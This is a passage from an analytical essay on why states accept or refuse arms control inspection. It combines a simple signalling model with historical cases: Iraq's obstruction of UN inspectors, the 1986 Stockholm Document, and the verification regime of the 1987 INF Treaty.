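With an exposure cost of 6, both types accept an inspection that stops a quarter of the cheating. The expansionist gets 4 from the agreement and keeps 9 of its cheating gain, for a total of 13, which is more than the 12 it would get by refusing. If the inspection stops half the cheating, the expansionist's total falls to 10, so it refuses. The security-seeking state still accepts because its payoff hasn't changed.

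An inspection that stops no cheating can't separate the types, however much it exposes, because the two conditions are identical when *p* is zero. Both types, including the expansionist, would accept inspection at an exposure cost of 9 and refuse it at 11. A government could horrify its own generals by letting foreign officers walk through its ministries and barracks, yet prove nothing about its intentions if the forbidden weapons would be somewhere else.

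In the third row of the table, reducing the exposure cost from 6 to 1 makes the agreement much more attractive to a peaceful state, but it also gives the expansionist enough benefit to make up for the cheating it must forgo. Both states accept, so acceptance no longer distinguishes them. To keep the expansionist out at this exposure cost, the inspection would have to stop at least three-quarters of the cheating.

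Exposure can therefore help separate the types, even though it costs both the same. In the earlier landlord example, a careless tenant who would accept losing the refundable deposit to get the flat may walk away if there is also a non-refundable fee. Like the fee, exposure can tip an expansionist into refusing, but only if the inspection could also catch it cheating.

The most doubtful assumption in this calculation is that *B* and *s* are the same for both types. An expansionist state that wants an agreement to gain time may value it more than a peaceful state does. With an exposure cost of 6 and half the cheating stopped, it would accept if the agreement were worth more than 12 to it.

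Unequal losses from exposure could even reverse the signal. Suppose a weak, peaceful state would lose 11 by exposing its defences, and a strong, expansionist state would lose only 3. At *p* = 0.5, the peaceful state refuses inspection, and the expansionist state accepts because 7 is more than 6. A rival that took acceptance as a sign of peaceful intent would then trust the expansionist state.

The calculation also uses the same cheating gain for every expansionist state. If gains vary, then with an exposure cost of 6 and half the cheating stopped, any expansionist with a gain below 8 would accept, so acceptance would rule out only those with more to gain. Expansionists also decide based on the *p* they expect, so one that is confident it can hide a factory will accept an inspection that would have caught it. The calculation includes no punishment for being caught beyond the lost gain. A heavy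 penalty would deter more expansionists without harming compliant states, provided the inspectors don't make false accusations.

### Why good inspection can be too dangerous

So far *p* and *s* have varied independently, but negotiators usually can't choose how much cheating to stop without affecting how much they expose. Coe and Vaynman built their model around this problem, which they call the *transparency–security trade-off*.

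Coe and Vaynman start by arguing that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can let the other side inspect it, and enough inspection would reveal any cheating. They therefore ask why states so often refuse inspection, even when both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

In the model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. In each round, the monitoring state either makes a peaceful offer or takes costly action, which could be war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up. The state that may arm decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in weapons. Allowing monitoring raises the chance that the monitoring state will detect an investment. It may also help that state in a conflict, because inspectors learn where to strike or whom to recruit.

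An agreement that relies on inspection has to meet two conditions. Inspection must be good enough that the inspected state would expect to be caught if it armed. It must also reveal so little of military value that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned. The first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum, so no agreement is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum. A promise by the monitoring state not to exploit the information would not solve this, because the inspected state has no way to enforce it.

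The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Reactors and enrichment plants, which produce the material for nuclear weapons, are large, few and hard to disguise. Turning that material into a weapon is a smaller activity that a state could carry out at any of many military bases and pass off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would need to visit a far larger number of sensitive sites. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Access to the bases might have helped the United States choose targets for a later attack.

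The danger of inspection also depends on where the inspected state keeps its other secrets. If civilian firms run the relevant sites and the press already reports on the armed forces, inspectors will learn little that a spy could not. If the army runs the sites and also protects the government from its own people, the same inspection is much more dangerous.

The illustration can include this trade-off by letting the exposure cost rise with *p*. Suppose *s* is 16 × *p*, with *B* still 10 and *g* still 12. A security-seeking state then accepts any inspection that stops less than about 63% of the cheating, and an expansionist refuses any that stops more than about 36%, so inspections between those levels separate the types. If exposure is more dangerous, say 40 × *p*, the range falls to between 19% and 25%. Both types would then refuse a rival that insists on stopping half the cheating. Some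 inspections still separate the types, but they are too weak to satisfy a rival that also wants protection from violations.

Accepting inspection also fails to reveal intent in the opposite case, where opening up carries no military risk. Coe and Vaynman prove that an agreement is then always possible, however tempted the inspected state is to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no agreement, and both would save the cost of arming. Strongly tempted states would therefore accept such an agreement, as would states with no wish to cheat.

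In Coe and Vaynman's model, each side already knows what the other wants and is uncertain only about whether the inspected state has invested in arms. The model was not meant to explain how states learn one another's types. They argue that sufficient monitoring makes trust unnecessary. This is right about catching violations, but not about judging what a state will do once the agreement ends.

### What a refusal shows

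In the illustration, turning inspectors away reveals that a state is expansionist when the exposure cost is known to be 6 and the inspection would stop half the cheating, since a peaceful state would accept. If the exposure cost is 11, a peaceful state refuses as well, so refusal doesn't reveal intent.

A rival often doesn't know how high a state's exposure cost is. Suppose its trust starts at 0.2, and it thinks costs of 6 and 11 are equally likely. Out of 100 possible states, all 80 expansionists refuse inspection, and so do the 10 of 20 security seekers whose cost is 11. Trust after a refusal is therefore 10 out of 90, or 0.11. A rival that was sure the cost was 6 would have concluded from a refusal that the state was certainly expansionist.

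Coe and Vaynman's model gives a further reason for caution. In the model, a state without an agreement stays closed even though everyone knows it is arming. It does so only because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

A state may resist inspection to hide weakness, as Britain did between the world wars. When the great powers discussed limits on air and land forces, France insisted on inspections to check them. The British Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that Britain's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know it. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against German attack, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared that revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" would show the French that the promise was worthless. France would therefore have been wrong to take British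 reluctance as a sign of hostile plans.

American officials had similar worries about their own sites. In 1984 the Defense Department wanted a chemical weapons treaty to give inspectors unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected, partly because they thought Washington should not propose terms it could not accept. According to a 1988 study by Rose Gottemoeller, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States had sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave it with the moral high ground. The Soviet refusals that followed were very poor evidence of Soviet intentions, because even a peaceful state would probably have rejected those terms.

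The most damaging misreading concerned Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to verify that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq repeatedly obstructed them, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it still had something to hide. But Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003.

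Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's obstruction to fear for Saddam Hussein's survival. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but a search would also reveal how he was guarded. The organisation that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places connected with that organisation or with the palaces.

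*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter based on captured Iraqi records, puts more weight on what Iraq expected to get in return for accepting inspection. UN economic sanctions were supposed to end once Iraq had disarmed, but Saddam and his advisers came to believe that Washington would keep them in place whatever Iraq did. Saddam described the choice as one between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them. In the illustration, this means *B* had fallen close to zero, so even a small exposure cost justified refusal. The chapter accepts that American demands also threatened the regime, but finds that this threat mattered more towards the end of the 1990s, especially after 1998.

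Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates. Officials feared that disclosures would anger Saddam, even when he had authorised them. Some apparent refusals may therefore have been failures to carry out a decision to cooperate.

These explanations for the obstruction may all be partly right, and none requires Iraq to have had hidden weapons. But Iraq is weaker evidence that *peaceful* states refuse inspection, because Saddam had invaded Kuwait and, according to Coe and Vaynman, planned to resume the weapons programmes once sanctions ended. His refusal would therefore have been less misleading about his intentions than it was about what Iraq possessed.

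A refusal is more revealing when the inspection on offer exposes little. If the exposure cost is only 1 and the inspection would stop 80% of the cheating, a security-seeking state gains 9 by accepting, while an expansionist would gain 9 and lose 9.6. A state that turns down those terms can't plausibly cite the danger to its legitimate secrets as its reason. Coe and Vaynman suggest getting closer to such terms by having a third party inspect everything and report only whether the state has complied. But the state has to trust the third party to keep its secrets, and Iraq had reason not to after the CIA penetrated the UN teams.

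## The Stockholm Document of 1986

The talks that produced the first Soviet acceptance of mandatory inspection opened in Stockholm in January 1984, a few weeks after Soviet delegates had walked out of negotiations on nuclear missiles and suspended those on troop reductions. For a time they were the only arms control talks between East and West. Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War* reconstructs them from British, French and American archives. NATO proposed practical measures against surprise attack and accidental war, including advance notice of exercises, exchanges of military information and inspection. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, proposed declarations, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and a treaty renouncing force.

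Soviet officials also objected to intrusive verification on principle. In 1981 the diplomat Viktor Israelyan told the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva that verification should not rest on "total distrust". Two years later Roland Timerbaev, a senior foreign ministry official, wrote that arms agreements had to start from some mutual trust. Wheeler and colleagues, who quote both men, have some sympathy for this view. But it was convenient for a government that wanted to keep its army hidden, because it made the demand for inspectors look like the real sign of bad faith.

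In December 1984 the two alliances agreed to discuss the renunciation of force alongside NATO's practical measures. The following year the Warsaw Pact began to propose specific figures, starting with thirty days' notice of exercises involving 20,000 or more ground troops. By October 1985 the delegations had settled which subjects the final document would cover, but their positions on inspection were still far apart.

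### The January statement

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev seemed to remove the obstacle when he announced a programme for nuclear disarmament and declared that verification was not a problem for the Soviet Union. His *Statement by the General Secretary* (1986) offered on-site inspection of the destruction of nuclear weapons, of a halt to nuclear tests and of the elimination of chemical weapons. It even proposed opening laboratories to inspectors to make sure that nobody was developing weapons for use in space.

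His passage on Stockholm was much more modest. He suggested lowering the size at which states would have to announce an exercise and leaving naval exercises to a later conference. The second was a real concession, but he did not mention inspection. Moscow was thus offering to admit inspectors under a series of agreements that did not yet exist, but made no such offer for the Stockholm talks, which had to finish by September.

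Kosaka's account of the programme's origins helps explain the mismatch. The Soviet military took the lead in drafting the programme and made it bold enough to please the new leader but too unrealistic for the West to accept. Gorbachev took it more seriously than the generals did. The offer could therefore be cheap talk to them even though Gorbachev meant it, and a reader in Washington had no way to tell whether it was sincere.

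Relations worsened in April, when American aircraft bombed Libya, which was friendly with Moscow, and the Soviet government cancelled a meeting of foreign ministers in response. At the end of the spring sessions, the British ambassador to the conference, Michael Edes, reported that most diplomats put the chance of an agreement at 50:50 or less.

Britain and West Germany began looking for a compromise. In June British officials considered making concessions on inspection, and West German officials proposed replacing inspection with better arrangements for observers at announced exercises. According to Kosaka, the joint package that the two governments gave the Soviet ambassador in July did not provide for on-site inspection. Moscow therefore had some reason to hold out for an agreement without inspectors, although the Americans still considered inspection essential.

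### The fight in Moscow

By then Gorbachev had already taken the other course. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) attributes the change to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation. Gorbachev had wanted better foreign relations from the start but had no concrete plan. Little changed while Andrei Gromyko, who had dominated Soviet diplomacy for decades, remained foreign minister. Shevardnadze, who replaced him in the summer of 1985, had no diplomatic experience. He drew on his colleagues' views and gave negotiators more discretion, which mattered a good deal in Stockholm.

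The General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB opposed inspection. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, considered the question on 26 June 1986. Gorbachev invited Grinevsky to attend, which was highly unusual for a diplomat of his rank, and supported him against Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff.

Akhromeyev reportedly accused Grinevsky of "state treason" more than once. Wheeler and colleagues take the story from a 2009 joint memoir by Grinevsky and Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator at Stockholm. Grinevsky was a party to the quarrel and was recalling it more than twenty years later, so the exact words may not be accurate. The quarrel itself seems well established. Hotta also describes a confrontation between the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff, and says that Soviet negotiating positions were partly improvised as a result.

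At the end of August, Akhromeyev went to Stockholm and announced the concession himself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, no chief of the Soviet General Staff had visited a Western country before. He addressed the conference in civilian clothes, as first deputy minister of defence, then put on his uniform for a news conference.

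The marshal's appearance in August was useful evidence that the army would carry out the decision, but it also hid how hard he had fought the decision. Bowen's theory that governments believe a leader who defies his own generals applies only if the other government can see the defiance. Historians can now count the June confrontation as evidence of Gorbachev's sincerity, but Western governments at the time saw a marshal presenting his country's policy.

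It is also hard to say how much Gorbachev was risking. The *Examiners' Report* on Hotta's later doctoral dissertation (Hosoya, Ogushi and Itabashi, 2025) says that the dissertation traces a line from the military's suppressed anger over Stockholm to the attempted coup of August 1991, but criticizes it for leaving the balance of power between the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry and the KGB unclear. Defying the generals was much more dangerous if they could have blocked the decision or brought Gorbachev down than if they could only complain. The coup doesn't settle the question, because by 1991 the army had far larger grievances than having four foreign officers watch an exercise.

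Military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, strongly resisted on-site inspection, according to Lars-Erik Lundin's policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute. If officers in peaceful countries disliked inspection too, Akhromeyev's anger shows that soldiers found it unpleasant, not that it threatened an aggressive plan.

### Chernobyl, Geneva or the Foreign Ministry

Wheeler and colleagues emphasise two events in explaining why Gorbachev overruled them. One is his first meeting with Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985, where both leaders pledged not to seek military superiority and Gorbachev began to think he could work with the president. The other is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. In their account, the disaster reinforced his belief that only a leap could break the cycle of suspicion and secrecy, and he took the first such leap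 a month later by instructing Grinevsky to accept inspection.

Hotta disagrees that Chernobyl was the decisive impetus for the agreement. In this account the change came from inside the government, as Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky gradually overcame the military and the KGB.

The timing slightly supports Hotta's account. Kosaka puts the decisive Politburo meeting in June, two months after the explosion, and the Los Angeles Times also dates the first signs of a turn in the talks to June. Wheeler and colleagues date the instruction to May, which would fit Chernobyl better, but the British ambassador saw no sign of a breakthrough that month. The two accounts may also be compatible, since a disaster that embarrassed the defenders of secrecy could have helped the Foreign Ministry win an argument it had already begun. Wheeler and colleagues say only that Chernobyl "reinforced" a belief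 Gorbachev was already forming.

The effect of the Geneva summit is harder to assess. Wheeler and colleagues leave open whether Gorbachev would have accepted inspection without having met Reagan. But by their account, he was disappointed in Reagan by the spring of 1986. Reagan had rejected Gorbachev's January programme, and one of Gorbachev's advisers recalled a feeling that the Soviet leader's outstretched hand had been left in mid-air. If trust in Reagan explains the decision, Gorbachev must have kept that trust despite his disappointment. He may equally have accepted inspection to find out whether the Americans would respond.

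Moscow also had a more ordinary motive. A senior American delegate told the Los Angeles Times that its main aim was a European disarmament conference, which it hoped to get approved at a meeting in Vienna that autumn. It knew this was impossible unless the Stockholm talks succeeded first. That deadline would explain why a decision that had waited two years came that summer.

These explanations have different implications for a rival trying to judge Soviet intent. Either type of state could want to get to the next conference, so accepting inspection for that reason reveals little. If Chernobyl persuaded Gorbachev that secrecy was dangerous in itself, acceptance reveals a change in how he thought, though not necessarily in what he wanted. In Hotta's explanation, the signal depended on three men, so it may have been good evidence about them but poor evidence about what the Soviet Union would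 do if their opponents took over.

### What the inspectors could do

The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) allows any of the thirty-five states to request an inspection if it doubts that another is complying. The request can cover an area anywhere in Europe, including Soviet territory as far as the Urals. The inspecting state must give its reasons, but a dispute over them cannot delay the visit.

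The host must agree within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36 hours of the request. It may refuse only if, in that calendar year, it has already received three inspections or one from the requesting state.

The inspection team has up to four members and 48 hours in the area. It may split into two groups and return to the same place as often as it likes. Inspectors may bring their own maps, cameras and binoculars. Officials of the host state accompany them throughout. Afterwards the inspecting state sends its report to every other participant.

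Inspectors have no right to enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft, or places to which the host normally restricts access. The host is supposed to keep restricted areas few and small, and it may not close off a training ground to avoid an inspection.

Akhromeyev's announcement had left most of the details open, and the delegates bargained over them for three weeks:

| Issue | Soviet position | NATO position | Result |
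|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections a state must accept each year | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Aircraft for inspections | Supplied by the host | Supplied by a neutral state | Chosen by mutual agreement |
| Exercise size at which a state must invite observers | 18,000 troops | 6,000 troops | 17,000 troops |

Both numbers ended up closer to the Soviet position. The Soviets also got their way on how to count inspections. NATO wanted to limit how many each state could request, which would have favoured an alliance of sixteen members over one of seven. The final text instead limits how many each state must accept.

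The two sides disagreed over whose aircraft inspectors should use. NATO feared that the host might supply a defective plane to frustrate an inspection, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported on 2 September. The Soviet side feared that a foreign plane would be used for spying. West German diplomats resolved the dispute with deliberately vague wording. Barry, the American negotiator, told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that inspectors would use the inspected state's aircraft, with some safeguards against abuse. He agreed that a press leak on 17 September had damaged his position by revealing that Washington was ready to accept Soviet planes.

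Moscow also made a concession without getting anything in return. Barry said the Soviets had earlier insisted on a permanent body for consultations as a condition of inspection, and then accepted inspection without one.

The rules came into force on 1 January 1987. Admitting the first inspectors would have revealed little about Soviet intent, because even an expansionist government would probably have let them in rather than wreck a new agreement during missile negotiations.

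### What a planner of surprise attack would have lost

If the Soviet government had been planning to attack Western Europe, a large exercise would have been the natural cover for assembling the troops. The Stockholm rules made that cover much less useful by requiring states to announce large exercises in advance. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. If the exercise involved more than 40,000 troops, the state had to list it in a calendar issued by 15 November of the previous year. For more than 75,000, it had to give notice a year earlier still, so an exercise in the summer of 1989 required an announcement by 15 November 1987.

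A government planning an attack would have given up surprise if it followed these rules. If it ignored them, it risked having foreign officers in the assembly area within a day or two of a request. A peaceful government that held the same exercises for training would have lost only some flexibility, and this difference is why accepting such rules can distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one.

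The opportunity was probably small, however. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the risks the agreement reduced, including surprise attack, "remote but still significant". Even an expansionist Soviet government had strong reasons not to start a war with a nuclear-armed alliance, so in the terms of the earlier illustration, the cheating gain was low for most expansionists.

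Satellites had also already made it hard to hide a concentration of 75,000 men, and a government would usually need evidence like satellite photographs before it knew where to ask for an inspection. Inspectors could count troops and tanks from close up and make it harder for the host to deny what the photographs showed. That was valuable, but a government that accepted inspectors took on only this additional risk of exposure.

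A determined planner could also have looked for gaps:

- An exercise that a government sprang on its own troops needed no advance notice, and no foreign observers unless it lasted more than 72 hours.
- A state could have provoked three inspections with harmless manoeuvres and then been free to refuse any more until January.
- Friendly states could have used up the quota on purpose. The negotiators evidently worried about something of this kind, because an annex records that states will not use their alliances to get round the inspection system.

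None of these would have made an invasion easy to hide, especially since Soviet troops stationed in East Germany or Poland fell under those countries' separate inspection quotas. But they reduced the share of cheating that inspections could be expected to stop.

Massing troops to frighten a neighbour was a more realistic use of the Soviet army than invading Western Europe, and Barry hoped the accord would inhibit such intimidation. For this purpose the notice rules mattered more than the inspectors, because intimidation works only if the neighbour can see the troops, and a government attempting it therefore has little to hide.

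An inspection could also reveal few secrets, because the four escorted officers spent two days among troops in the field and could not enter bases or vehicles. Accepting inspections was still a large break with habit for the secretive Soviet government, and the arrangement was lopsided, since the inspection zone covered the western Soviet Union but no American territory.

What Moscow withheld is also informative. NATO wanted an annual exchange of data on the size and location of forces in Europe, but Moscow refused. This is weak evidence of its intent, because such data could help an attacker choose targets, and West Germany's compromise had offered to drop the demand. According to Barry, the Soviet side also refused to identify the divisions taking part in an exercise, which Western states had been doing since 1975. This refusal is harder to excuse because, as the Los Angeles Times noted,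 the major intelligence services already knew most of the data NATO had asked for, so naming a few divisions would hardly have endangered Soviet security. Habitual secrecy could explain it as well as hostile plans could, but the refusal suggests that the new openness was still limited.

In Kydd's model, Stockholm looks like a first step with small stakes, which some expansionists would also take. It removed no tanks or missiles, and it was only politically binding. When D'Amato asked what would happen after a proven violation, Barry could suggest only that the other states might suspend their own obligations. A government counting on surprise would have been more reluctant to agree, so Soviet acceptance should have raised Western trust, but it could not have raised it very far.

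The agreement mattered more as a precedent. Wheeler and colleagues point out that it raised the prospect of equally demanding inspection of nuclear weapons, where the Soviet Union had far more to hide and lose. Barry also saw inspections of exercises as practice for what he called "the much more demanding task" of monitoring arms reductions.

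## The INF Treaty of 1987

The next agreement allowed inspectors into nuclear missile bases. Intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) are ground-launched missiles that can fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, far enough for a missile in West Germany to hit the Soviet Union or one in the western Soviet Union to hit Britain. In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate, and two years later Reagan proposed that both sides give up all their longer-range INF missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983 and returned in March 1985.

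Gorbachev's statement of January 1986 promised on-site inspection, but his negotiators in Geneva offered little detail that spring. They wanted to settle the reductions first and turned down an American proposal for a separate working group on verification, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988). The agency wrote this history for the Senate and gave American persistence most of the credit, so its judgements of Soviet motives need more caution than its dates and its descriptions of each side's proposals.

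### From Reykjavik to the global ban

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and agreed in principle that each side could keep 100 warheads on longer-range INF missiles, none of them in Europe. Gorbachev also accepted in principle that the two sides would exchange data on their missiles, watch each other destroy the surplus and inspect what remained. But he made all of this conditional on limits to Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In December his negotiators were still reluctant to discuss details, including how inspectors would observe the destruction.

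Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* attributes the decision largely to a memorandum from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev. Yakovlev argued that, given the strength of the Republican right and the coming presidential election, Gorbachev had to sign a separate INF treaty soon if he wanted a treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was still in office. The Politburo agreed on 26 February, and Gorbachev announced the change two days later. By then, Soviet scientists who doubted that missile defence would work had also made his circle less afraid of it.

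The American agency counted this as at least the fourth time Moscow had linked the INF talks to other issues or dropped such a link. Washington therefore had some reason to wait to see whether the change would last.

The United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March and its verification terms on 12 March. Each side would list its missiles and the places where it kept them, and the other side could inspect those places at short notice and monitor some of them continuously. Washington also asked to inspect "suspect sites", unlisted places where missiles might be hidden.

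How much inspection Moscow was willing to accept in the spring of 1987 is unclear. Savranskaya and Blanton write that in late March it proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which was more than Washington would accept. The National Security Archive (2019), the research institute where both work, also credits the Soviet side with most of the proposals for more intrusive inspection. But according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April left out inspections of suspect sites and inspections to check the initial data. It instead asked for access to American bases in third countries and to private factories working for the government. Soviet officials soon claimed publicly that their approach was stricter, while their negotiators in Geneva could not explain key parts of it.

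Both accounts may be right, since a government can announce a sweeping principle and leave it out of its draft. The announcement committed Moscow to little until it put the principle into treaty language. The specific Soviet demands would also have burdened the United States more, because it had far more foreign bases and its weapons makers were private companies. Moscow could have made those demands sincerely or expecting Washington to refuse.

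Wheeler and colleagues date Moscow's acceptance of inspections at missile production and storage sites to June 1987. This roughly fits the American agency's account, in which Soviet negotiators began to set out their verification position between 16 June and 2 July. These negotiations were better evidence than the March announcement because they dealt with particular places and procedures that Moscow would have to abide by.

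On 22 July Gorbachev told an Indonesian newspaper that he would accept a worldwide ban. He gave up the 100 warheads he had wanted to keep in Soviet Asia and also agreed to eliminate missiles with ranges between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. A ban is easier to verify than a ceiling because finding a single missile proves a violation. To prove that a state has exceeded a ceiling, inspectors have to count all its missiles at one time.

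The negotiators still had to agree on what inspectors could do. Soviet officials at first resisted short-notice visits, saying the host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. They also assumed inspectors would only count the missiles the host showed them. Under the final text, inspectors would reach a site within a few hours of naming it and could look into any structure there large enough to hold a banned missile. Moscow handed over its missile data in four instalments, the last on 2 December. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington six days later.

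### Washington draws back

By then the United States had withdrawn its demand to inspect suspect sites. Time magazine called the easing of American demands an extraordinary turnaround for Reagan, because he and other conservatives had long insisted on the strictest possible verification.

The U.S. government gave two reasons for deciding against "anywhere, anytime" inspection. The worldwide ban made some inspections less necessary, and any right that Americans gained in the Soviet Union would also apply to Soviet inspectors in the United States. The government concluded that access to suspect Soviet sites was not worth opening its own sensitive facilities and private property to inspection. A senior official was blunter in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say*, published on the day of the signing: "we don't want the Soviets to go anytime, anywhere, anyplace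 in the United States."

The ban alone can't explain Washington's retreat on inspections, because it made hidden missiles illegal but did not help anyone find them. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the deputy director conceded that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden INF missiles. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would go further. Washington gave up some chance of catching Soviet cheating to protect its own secrets.

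There is no direct proof that American officials made the March demand because they expected Moscow to reject it. Negotiators often ask for more than they need, and in March both sides still expected to keep some missiles, which made wider inspection more useful. But the American government reviewed the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into its sites only after Moscow had begun to accept inspection. This timing is easier to understand if the government had not previously expected to admit them. Such an expectation would also fit the earlier American habit, described in Gottemoeller's study, of proposing inspections that the United States would not have considered safe for itself.

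A Soviet refusal in March would have revealed little about Soviet intentions, since the United States rejected similar terms a few months later despite having no evident plan to keep illegal missiles. The United States resembled the security-seeking state in the earlier illustration, which accepts inspection at an exposure cost of 6 and refuses it at 11. A Soviet analyst who took the American retreat as a sign of planned cheating would have made the same mistake that Americans had often made about Moscow.

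One test of a demand for inspection is whether the state making it would accept the same inspection at home. The test is imperfect because the same rule can expose one state much more than another. For example, a right for inspectors to enter any arms factory would have raised questions of private property in the United States but not in the Soviet Union.

### What the inspectors could see

The remaining inspection rules were still far more demanding than the Stockholm rules. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the inspection agency's official history, reports that states carried out only five inspections under the Stockholm Document in 1987. In the INF Treaty's first year, the two superpowers had the right to conduct more than 340.

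Verification started from the data each side declared. According to the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), each government had to list its missiles, launchers and related facilities and update the figures every six months. It could keep missiles only at listed locations or in transit between them, so a missile found anywhere else was a violation, whatever explanation the host gave. In *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, Richter counts 130 sites open to inspection on the Soviet side, including some in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 on the American side, including some in five West European countries.

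The treaty provided for several kinds of inspection:

- *Baseline inspections* checked the declared figures. Teams visited the listed sites in July and August 1988, and the Americans averaged about two inspections a day.
- *Elimination inspections* confirmed the destruction of the missiles. Inspectors watched crews burn, crush, cut up or blow up the parts, and the Soviet side destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them unarmed.
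- *Close-out inspections* confirmed that a base or facility no longer had any banned missiles or equipment.
- *Quota inspections* were short-notice visits to current or former missile sites. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.
- *Continuous monitoring* placed up to 30 resident inspectors outside one missile plant in each country for up to 13 years.

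In a quota inspection, the visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but did not yet name the site. Once it did, the host had an hour to stop banned items from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Inspectors could post people at the exits and search any vehicle big enough to carry a banned item.

The monitored plants were at Votkinsk in the Urals and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. In October 1987 Soviet negotiators disclosed that part of the SS-25 looked so much like part of the SS-20 that an inspector could not easily tell them apart. They then proposed that Americans monitor the plant, reviving an American idea that U.S. officials had come to think unnecessary. In return, Soviet inspectors could monitor the Magna plant, which had made rocket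 motors for the American Pershing II.

This arrangement exposed a Soviet intercontinental missile that the treaty did not cover in order to rule out one that it banned. Lajoie, the American general who ran the inspections, explains in *The INF Treaty* that inspectors at Votkinsk measured missile railcars leaving the plant and could look inside eight missile canisters a year. They were also about to install an X-ray machine, but they could not enter the plant.

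The Soviets refused to admit inspectors to bases that had only SS-25s. Instead, up to six times a year, the United States could require them to open the garage roofs at one of these bases and move the missiles outside for satellites to photograph. The photographs helped show whether SS-20s were hidden there.

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) counted the inspections up to June 1994:

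| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Quota | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

Most of the difference comes from the larger number of Soviet sites. Both sides used all their quota inspections in the first six years, which suggests that both still thought checking was necessary.

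The inspections were not always smooth. Soviet officials first told the Americans that the SS-20 was too unstable to handle outside its canister, but eventually took one out, separated its stages and let the inspectors weigh and measure them. Richter describes a nine-day dispute at Votkinsk in which Soviet officials barred the Americans from X-raying three railcars because the two sides had not yet agreed that the machine was ready for use. The American secretary of state protested, and a meeting of experts settled the matter. Lajoie also recalls that when it began to rain during an inspection at a secret Soviet test range, several of his inspectors took shelter inside an opened missile canister. A few years earlier, when he was a military attaché in Moscow, he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the range.

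These rules closed the easiest routes to cheating. A government could not keep banned missiles at its existing bases or go on assembling them at Votkinsk without a high risk of discovery. It could still hide missiles in an unlisted warehouse, where inspectors had no right to go. Some estimates reported by the Los Angeles Times put the number that either side might have hidden at up to 300. Many experts thought the chance of catching a violation would be below 50% in the first years but might later rise to 90%, mainly because a cheating government would have to flight-test its ageing missiles, and such tests are easy to detect from outside the country. Much of the protection against hidden missiles therefore came from national technical means, which did not require the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors.

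The gain from cheating was also limited. Kenneth Adelman, the outgoing head of the American arms control agency, pointed out that Moscow could legally aim longer-range missiles at the same European targets. He added that secret missiles would be useless for intimidating Western Europe. Accepting inspection was therefore evidence that Moscow did not plan to keep SS-20s, but weaker evidence that it had given up other ways of threatening its neighbours.

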